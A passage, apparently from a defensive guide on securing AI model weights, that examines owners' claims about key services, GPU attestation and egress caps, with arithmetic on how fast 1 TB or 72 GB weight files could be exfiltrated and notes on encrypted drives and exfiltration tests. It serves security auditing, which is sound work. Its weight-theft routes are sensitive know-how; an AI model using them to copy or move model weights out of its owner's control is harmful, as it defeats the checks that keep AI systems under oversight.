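4. The thief decrypts the weights on an ordinary computer.

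The thief doesn't have to touch the owner's machines. GPU attestation may not help because, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the main processor's enclave.

The owner should therefore be able to say which individual chips the key service accepts and who can touch them. A good answer is a list of registered chips in locked cages, with regular inspections, while "any up-to-date Intel processor" is a bad one. If the answer is good, the next thing to ask for is the program's release policy.

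### "Egress is limited, so theft takes months"

This can be true for a quiet service. If an internal model sends out at most 1 GB a day, a thief needs about 2.7 years to take 1 TB through that connection, or 72 days to take the 72 GB copy. On the example server, the cap in clause 5 allows the 1 TB theft in ten days and the 72 GB theft in 17 hours. To make the theft of the full file take 90 days, the cap would have to be 11 GB a day, but the compressed answers alone need 55 GB a day. An owner who promises that stealing the file from such a server would take months must also be relying on checks of the answers.

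The *SL5 Standard* explicitly assumes that the model is substantially larger than the outputs that have to leave. If it isn't, the owner needs other controls. The standard also requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted physical media, which bypass the limiter. A drive with 1 TB of encrypted weights fits in a pocket, and the safety of those weights depends on the key and on the people who carry the drive.

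Even a cap low enough to delay the theft of the weights for months wouldn't protect a key or prevent distillation.

The claim also leaves out the response, and a three-month delay is useless if nobody notices the theft for four months. The *SL5 Standard* includes regular exfiltration tests, so the best question is how much data got out in the last test before someone closed the connection. The owner should then compare that amount with the size of the smallest useful copy.
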